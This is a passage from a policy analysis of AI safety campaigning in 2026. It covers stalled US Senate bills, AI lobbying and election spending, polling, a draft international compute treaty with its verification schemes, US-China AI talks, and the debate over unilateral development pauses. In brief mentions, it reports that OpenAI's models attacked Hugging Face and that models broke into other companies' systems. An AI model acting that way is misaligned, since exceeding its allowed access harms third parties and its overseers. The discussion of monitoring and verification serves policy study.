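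The letter stated its minimum demands clearly, which helps negotiators know what they can trade, but it came late. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A campaign that starts looking for agreed text after an incident will probably miss an opportunity that short.

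Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill.

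Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and argued that the United States was in a race with China. He said he shared the safety concerns and was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

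Any senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so the objection doesn't show whether most senators supported the bill. The bill didn't have a number yet. The usual route requires a committee's approval or the leadership's help, and then normally 60 votes to end debate. Requests like Warner's are useful mainly for making opponents explain themselves in public.

There was some Republican support. Josh Hawley wanted mandatory testing before release, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. But Congress can ignore several competing bills more easily than one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation.

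The Congress that meets in January will have Democratic majorities, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light regulation. That's plausible, although Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If neither side can get its preferred federal law, the existing state laws stay in force, which gives safety organisations a reason to turn down a bad compromise.

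### Lobbying and election money

Developers' federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported about $260,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Anthropic went from $280,000 to about $3.1 million over the same period. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, though much of that was unrelated to AI. Adding these figures together would overstate these companies' spending against regulation, since Anthropic lobbies for some of the rules that safety organisations want.

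Election spending has grown even faster. Stan cites $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026. Leading the Future started with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and had just over $20 million left in November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First but barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei's personal $1 million did not carry that restriction.

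The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on Bores. They then became much more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, listed the competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups took part. These are the largest sums AI groups spent in the races with a result by the next morning. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger rules.

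| Race | AI money | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
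| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |

Stan gives a higher figure of $4.8 million for South Carolina.

### What the results can prove

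Party explains the results in the table at least as well as voters' rejection of the AI industry does. The Republican lost six of the seven races, whether the money came from people who wanted more regulation or less. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and other rich donors also did badly. Gioino (2026) reported in 'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics' that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

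A high win rate proves just as little, because a super PAC can raise it by backing candidates who are already likely to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White explains that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won 86 of 93 races, but most of these were safe. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. A better test of a super PAC is to exclude safe races and compare its candidates' results with earlier polls or with the results of similar candidates who got no money.

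The Bores primary isn't a clean test either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI safety. At least one early ad from Leading the Future attacked Bores over his past work for Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities, which voters might dislike whatever they think about AI. The result suggests that $15 million can't save a candidate who would otherwise lose, but we don't know how Bores would have done if neither network had been involved.

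Campaign spending can also deter legislators without changing an election result. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. Safety groups use the same kind of threat. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules. Election results wouldn't show this deterrence, so the best evidence would come from comparing what legislators sponsor and vote for before and after such threats.

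The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had an average persuasive effect of about zero. Most voters already know which party they support. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't settle the choice. A funder who wants to spend on elections should probably start with those, though not necessarily with a $15 million race.

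American charities can't support or oppose candidates, and tax rules limit their lobbying. A charity that opts into the fixed spending scale may use up to 20% of its first $500,000 in annual spending for lobbying and smaller percentages of the rest, with a yearly lobbying cap of $1 million. Several safety organisations therefore have a separate lobbying arm, whose donors get no tax deduction.

### What the polls found

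Polls on SB 1047 had opposite results depending on how they described the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. In July 2024, 59% supported it and 20% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce told people that the bill would create a new state agency, might cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and could drive companies out of the state. When the bill was described this way, 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

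The institute designed the most informative poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, so that respondents read arguments both sides could accept. In that poll, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Most Californians probably favoured the bill once somebody explained it to them, but few would have had an opinion otherwise.

National polls have also favoured rules. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose between two positions, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Because the question combined safety with data security, a more familiar worry, the result doesn't show how many people want rules against catastrophes. The question also didn't mention China or the cost of the rules.

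Votes are harder to dismiss than polls. Stan reports that in November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats. But people can vote against a data centre because of its electricity use, water use or noise. A safety organisation can work with these voters, but it can't assume they will support licensing for frontier models.

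### Whether opinion moves legislators

Legislators often don't know what their constituents think, and some change their votes when they find out. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a plan to spend a budget surplus, and sent the local results to a random half of the state's representatives. Representatives who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their district wanted. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points.

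Neither experiment involved an industry with $100 million to spend, and the effects would probably be smaller on a bill that had already divided the parties. But the experiments do suggest that local poll results are more useful than another national poll. A campaign could poll the districts of ten undecided legislators and get constituents to call them, which would cost little compared with a primary campaign.

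ControlAI tries to persuade legislators directly. From late 2024 to May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, many of whom they had reached by cold email. More than a third of those they met agreed to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed.

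This is a good result for a small organisation. It suggests that many politicians hadn't thought much about the subject and were willing to listen, as PauseAI's member of the European Parliament was. But legislators who accept a meeting are more likely to be sympathetic, and a backbencher risks very little by signing a statement. Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models before taking office in 2024, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025. ControlAI's next results should therefore be judged by amendments, votes and ministers' decisions rather than by signatures.

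### The opponents' case

Opponents of these laws say regulation can destroy useful products before anyone knows they were possible, and there is evidence for this from other technologies. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared and launches of new apps fell by half, according to the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. Some of the lost apps would have abused people's data, but many users lost something they valued.

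A law like SB 53 is much less likely to do this, because it covers a handful of very rich companies and requires little of them. The objection is stronger against stricter laws. An approval law that delays every frontier model by three months also delays whatever those models would have contributed to medicine or science, and supporters should count that as a drawback. Londono reasonably wants rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation, but this doesn't settle what to do when a precaution would delay a release.

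The argument about China also depends on what the law requires. Publishing a framework takes a few employees a few weeks, so it can't plausibly erase a US lead of several months. A limit on the pace of development could, unless China slows down too. Cruz used the argument against Warner's bill, which required 45 days' access before release. The delay would be small if developers gave access during testing they would have done anyway. If they had to finish the model first, the delay might use up a quarter of a six-month lead, although they would presumably be working on the next model in the meantime.

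Small companies have the most reason to fear a patchwork of state laws, because a large developer can pay lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules and a start-up can't. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave the patchwork as a reason for national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But only three states have passed frontier AI laws, and all three concentrate on large developers. The patchwork could grow, and a safety organisation can answer the complaint by asking states to use the same definitions and reporting forms, even where one state's duties are stricter.

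### Signs that a campaign is failing

Campaigns rarely end in obvious defeat. More often the bill passes but does little, so directors and funders should decide beforehand which concessions would make them withdraw their support.

The most common warning sign is that a bill loses every duty except disclosure. This happened to SB 1047's successor and to the RAISE Act. The weaker bills may still have been worth accepting, because there was no stronger law to lose. But a disclosure-only law is a failure if the campaign needed it to make careless rivals take precautions. A simple test is whether the latest draft would force any developer to delay, change or cancel a model.

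A weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws is worse than no federal law. If negotiators had removed the larger penalties and the power to block releases from the July FRONTIER Act but kept its pre-emption clause, the sponsors could still have announced a bipartisan safety law. Safety organisations should say in advance that they will oppose a bill if it is weakened in this way. Pre-emption should at least expire on a fixed date, as it would have in the June draft.

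A law that looks strong can also fail because of its timetable. If most of its duties start 18 months after it passes, opponents have that long to delay them again. They did this in Colorado, where the original law never took effect.

A law's enforcement budget also needs checking, though it gets less attention than the text. An attorney general with no technical staff can't tell whether a developer has followed its framework. Examining 20 major models a year as thoroughly as METR examined Anthropic would take roughly 12 full-time assessors, who would cost about $3.6 million a year at $300,000 each. The two AI networks spent nearly six times that amount on one primary in New York.

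## Binding rules between countries

A national law binds only the developers that the country's authorities can reach. If an American statute makes OpenAI and Anthropic wait before each release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek can still release models without waiting. Opponents, including Ted Cruz when he blocked Warner's bill, argue that such a law only moves the overtaking problem abroad. A safety organisation that campaigns for domestic rules needs an answer to this argument even if it never works on foreign policy.

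### Whether a national law hands the lead to China

Part of the objection is that Chinese developers would be less careful. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 lacks many of the safeguards that American developers build into their models. This makes being overtaken more dangerous, so under the break-even rule a careful country should accept less risk of it.

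The other part is about power. Amodei wants a slower pace but says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

How much of the lead a law costs depends on how much it slows developers down. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, the average gap Epoch AI found, and both countries' developers have been improving at the same speed. If a law cuts the American speed to a fraction k of the Chinese speed, the lead lasts for

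7 / (1 − k) months

American developers would lose their seven-month lead over Chinese developers in almost six years if a law slowed them by 10%, in 14 months if it halved their speed, and in seven months if it stopped them completely. These figures assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too, while theft would help them catch up faster.

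Export controls can make the lead last longer by keeping advanced chips out of China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them again to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it can still buy, because it wants to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. But the controls also give China a reason to develop an independent chip industry. An international agreement would be easier to check if a few known factories made all the chips, so controls that prolong the lead now could make verification harder later.

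China's government has its own reasons to want control over AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The United States has no such approval before release, though China's version mostly concerns political content. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while it is behind, since rules that slow the leader help whoever is second. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that China is serious about cooperation.

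A large market's rules can also bind foreign companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect": companies often follow the EU's rules everywhere because making a second version of a product is expensive. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that sells there, wherever it trains its models. But a developer can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did with a new Llama model in 2024. In August 2025, the European Commission's first list of companies that had signed its code of practice for AI models included no Chinese developers. The effect is weakest for companies that earn most of their money at home, and it doesn't reach models that a company uses only internally.

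The China objection is therefore much stronger against limits on the pace of AI development than against disclosure, testing or audits. Even so, a country that halved its developers' pace would have about a year to get its rivals to accept a similar limit.

### What a treaty would contain

MIRI has published the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains draft articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers can do so safely, which might take decades. It would limit both research and computing power, with computing power measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip.

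| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 operations but within those limits | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
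| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power that triggers California's law, and DeepSeek used about four times that limit to train its R1 model. The rule on chips would affect few private individuals, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Someone who cheated by training a model on 16 unmonitored H100s would make slow progress at first. Together the chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so at half that rate they would need four years to reach 10^24 operations. But if algorithms keep getting six times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally good model in about six weeks. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues use a slower estimate, threefold a year, but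 reach the same conclusion.

Governments would use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factories. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored data centres to tell whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might later reduce the need for visits. To monitor research, governments would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

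An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and in an emergency its head could change them immediately for 30 days. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites. Since the council acts only by consensus, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote against it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country gathering its own intelligence about the other.

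If a country broke the rules, the others would first use a dispute process, then diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and finally other means of disrupting the project. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Countries that don't join would lose access to AI chips. These measures might work against a small country, but neither superpower can safely use force against the other's data centres. If the United States or China broke the rules, the main penalty would probably be that the other started racing again.

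Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. They argue that racing is worse in every way that matters, including the risk of abuse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have unlimited power. They also accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and describe a staged version that starts with transparency and trust-building measures.

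The draft may already be out of date. Its rules focus on training, and Scher and colleagues warn that the rules would also have to cover inference once AI can substantially automate AI research. A year later, METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. A new draft would probably need to control what existing models do inside data centres, which is more intrusive than limiting training.

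### A smaller agreement

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks on AI risks and incidents, with a narrow agenda, which governments could start immediately. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such talks last when they are regular, their scope stays narrow and both sides find them useful.

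Talks of this kind set no limits and give nobody a right to inspect, so they can't stop one country from overtaking another. They could still produce things that a treaty would need, such as a shared definition of a serious incident and officials who know their counterparts. Such talks are also fragile. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024.

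### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first discussed AI within their trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the White House says "super intelligence" where China says "AI". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

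In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary didn't mention this. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This builds on a 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is a useful promise about how armies use AI, but it doesn't slow AI development, and neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

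The incident channel is the most concrete result, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the article, worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

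Earlier hotlines set a discouraging precedent. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which would be too slow to help if AI agents were spreading through computer networks. A channel for AI needs technical staff who are always on duty, and both sides should test it with harmless messages.

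Trump and Xi will have another chance to work out the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so the AI talks could suffer if trade relations worsen.

### The summits, the United Nations and China's proposals

Governments have also discussed AI safety at several international summits, but none was held to negotiate a treaty. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit in 2024 produced the companies' voluntary commitments. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding declaration. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused more on development and access than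 on catastrophic risk. The summits' most lasting contribution is probably the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries summarise the evidence.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments on AI. Both cover only civilian AI, and neither can impose obligations. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it protects human rights and democracy and does not limit how capable models may become.

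China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman saying so three days after the state visit, although he also welcomed talks with the United States. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for risk-based testing and for AI to stay under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures, which in practice means American export controls. China's action plan of July 2025 covers safety, infrastructure and help for developing countries, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time.

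These documents give a negotiator a starting point, because China has publicly accepted that AI could escape human control. But they don't propose a limit on capabilities or offer inspections. Their proposals would also give China an influence over global rules that it lacks in talks between the leading Western companies and their governments. The United States hasn't offered a limit or inspections either, so nobody has tested whether China would accept them.

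### What made earlier agreements possible to check

People who favour an AI treaty often compare it with nuclear arms control or the protection of the ozone layer, and sceptics compare it with the ban on biological weapons.

| Agreement | How long did it take? | What could outsiders check? | How well did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5 years | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | It largely ended such tests, but underground tests continued |
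| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | Missiles, bases and a factory in each country | Both sides destroyed all their missiles of this type, but the US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years after a framework treaty, 13 after scientists' first warning | Production figures and gases in the atmosphere | Every UN member joined, and the ozone layer is recovering |
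| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 3 years | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |

Nuclear negotiators usually limited what they could count. The test ban left out underground explosions because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Early treaties on long-range missiles limited launchers rather than warheads because satellites could see launchers. Large data centres are expensive, use a lot of power and, like launchers, are hard to hide, but how a country uses them is much harder to see.

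The Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and even a small laboratory can be dangerous. Countries spent six years negotiating inspections before the United States rejected the result in 2001, saying inspections would endanger commercial secrets without catching cheats. Algorithms present the same problem. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that there is a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but the same AI model can advance science and help someone kill people.

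MIRI's draft treaty would regulate chips and ban some research. The chip rules resemble a nuclear treaty and are plausible, though difficult. The research ban, which is closer to a biological weapons treaty, is the weakest part, but the rest of the treaty depends on it because better algorithms would let violators get by with fewer chips.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for people who campaign for domestic laws. The United States had banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting gases in 1978, and American manufacturers expected more rules. In 1986 their main lobby group supported international limits, which would bind their foreign competitors too. A strict national AI law could similarly lead developers to support a treaty. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as MIRI's draft treaty would deny chips to countries that didn't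 join.

But a few companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes, whereas AI developers have no safer product that would earn them as much as frontier models. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the gases in the atmosphere, while a secret training run gives off no comparable signal. In 2018, scientists noticed unexpected emissions of a banned gas. Others later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

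Even the successful agreements sometimes failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept many countries from getting nuclear weapons, yet India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested them, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Scher and colleagues think that one unauthorised superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so their treaty would have to work better than any before it. An agreement meant only to gain a year or two for safety research could tolerate more cheating, because a secret project would matter only if it could catch up in that time.

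Six years of negotiation would be far too slow at the current speed of AI development. But diplomats finished the nuclear test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. They could finish that quickly because experts had already spent years on the technical questions.

### Verification research

This history makes verification research worthwhile for a safety organisation, even while no government wants a treaty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check large AI projects, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work together, but some of the technology still has to be built or properly tested.

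The hardest requirement is to show an inspector that a data centre is obeying the rules without revealing the model or the company's methods. An organisation could pay one team to build a monitoring device and another to defeat it. Ideally, both teams would include American and Chinese engineers, since neither government will trust a device that only the other side has examined. Finding that a device fails would also be useful, because governments would then know not to rely on it.

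In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring on its territory, and the following year it agreed to inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy, so the charity can't take most of the credit. But the agreement showed that a private organisation can test a government's willingness to accept monitoring before diplomats commit themselves.

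### Unofficial talks

In diplomacy, Track 2 meetings are between people without an official role, while Track 1.5 meetings include officials attending in a private capacity. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into both. The best-known example of such meetings is Pugwash, a series of conferences where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Historians often credit it with helping to prepare the test ban and the 1972 limits on missile defences, mainly by giving Soviet scientists arguments to take home to their leaders.

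The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The agreement shows that Chinese and Western experts share the concern, but neither the Chinese nor the US government has adopted the red lines, and Chinese participants may not be free to disagree with official policy.

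Ideas from unofficial work sometimes reach governments. In 2024 an article in Lawfare proposed a hotline for AI incidents, two years before Trump and Xi agreed to one. The article may not have influenced them, since hotlines are an obvious idea with a precedent from 1963. A funder can get better evidence by asking whether officials requested a briefing, attended a meeting or used the participants' wording. It's reasonable to keep funding talks that have no visible result for a few years, because a trusted contact is most valuable in a crisis, but the participants should at least be people their own governments consult.

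### Lobbying for negotiations

Campaigners can also press their government to start negotiating. PauseAI, MIRI and the #TeamHuman campaign all want an international agreement, but the US president publicly opposes global rules. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate's approval, but a successor can abandon it more easily.

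The closest precedent is the movement to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Ronald Reagan never accepted a freeze, though he later signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Some historians think public pressure pushed him towards negotiation, while others give more credit to Gorbachev or to the American military build-up. The campaign against landmines got a treaty much faster, about 14 months after Canada invited countries to negotiate one in 1996, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and an agreement on frontier AI would fail without them.

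Safety organisations can ask for smaller steps that don't require Trump to change his mind about global rules. Congress could fund verification research and require officials to report on whether they could detect a large secret training run. It could also ask the administration to agree with China on what counts as an incident and who would answer a hotline between the two countries. A request this specific is easier to judge than a demand for a treaty, because people can check within a year whether the hotline has trained staff and agreed definitions.

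## Whether to pause or resign without waiting for others

A company can stop a training run, and an employee can resign, without anyone else's agreement, whereas a treaty needs at least two governments and a law needs a majority of legislators. Anyone who expects a treaty or a strong law to come too late has to decide whether to pause or resign without waiting for others. In autumn 2026, several writers who take the dangers of AI seriously disagreed publicly about this.

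### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander began the dispute with an essay called *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Under the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take alignment seriously should stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Under SURA, their worried employees should also quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if they think their employer is better than its rivals. A country that takes the problem seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever China or anyone else does.

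Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. The label covers several proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty. His Plan C applies if there is no global pause. Under it, the companies that take alignment seriously build up a joint lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together, work on making it safe, and release it just before the others catch up. This is the plan of using a lead to work on safety, but with a small group of companies instead of one.

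According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A is worth trying but will probably fail, and that much of the hope for a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C, which needs leading companies with safety-minded staff and time to spare. If the careful companies stop and the careful employees leave, those still racing will be the ones who worry least. Alexander also thinks SURA would reduce the chance of getting Plan A.

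His last claim matters a lot, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would turn out well 90% of the time, while Plan C turns out well 60% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Now suppose SURA raises the chance of a global pause to 30%. If it also cuts Plan C's success rate to 50%, the total falls to 62%. If it cuts the rate only to 58%, the total rises to about 68%. So Alexander has to show that the harm to Plan C outweighs the benefit of a more likely global pause, unless he is right that SURA makes a global pause less likely too.

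The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies reduce risk by taking expensive precautions, which they can afford only if they have a lead and some market power. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead. He compares such a pause to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI models and would lose business in a pause, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are entirely independent of the sponsorship.

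Decker's argument rests mostly on the three-year estimate, which depends partly on his view that AI is unlikely to improve suddenly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes that assumption less safe. GPT-2 is also a poor comparison for models that have broken into other companies' systems. His better point is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasts until then might never end, which is a good reason to give a pause an end date.

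### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a frontier developer stops its frontier training runs, or all its capability research, and starts again if others don't pause too. The developer moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival, and offers to adapt the definition as others join.

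This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its safety staff, goes on earning money and gives up only part of its lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if everyone carries on and 12% if rivals join the pause. If they don't join, an eight-week pause raises the risk to 21%, and an open-ended one raises it to 25%. The eight-week pause then reduces risk if the chance that rivals will join is above 11%, and the open-ended pause does so only if that chance is above 38%. These numbers are invented too, but a time limit will usually make a pause a better bet when nobody knows what rivals will do.

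A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the opposite calculation for Anthropic. If things go well about 80% of the time when Anthropic moves quickly, and only about 60% of the time when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But this calculation assumes that stopping means leaving the race for good, and a company that stops for eight weeks is still in it.

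Irving also disputes the idea that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to a simple one. A company with a conditional policy has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies don't usually do. His own proposal has the same difficulty, since somebody has to judge whether the others have followed.

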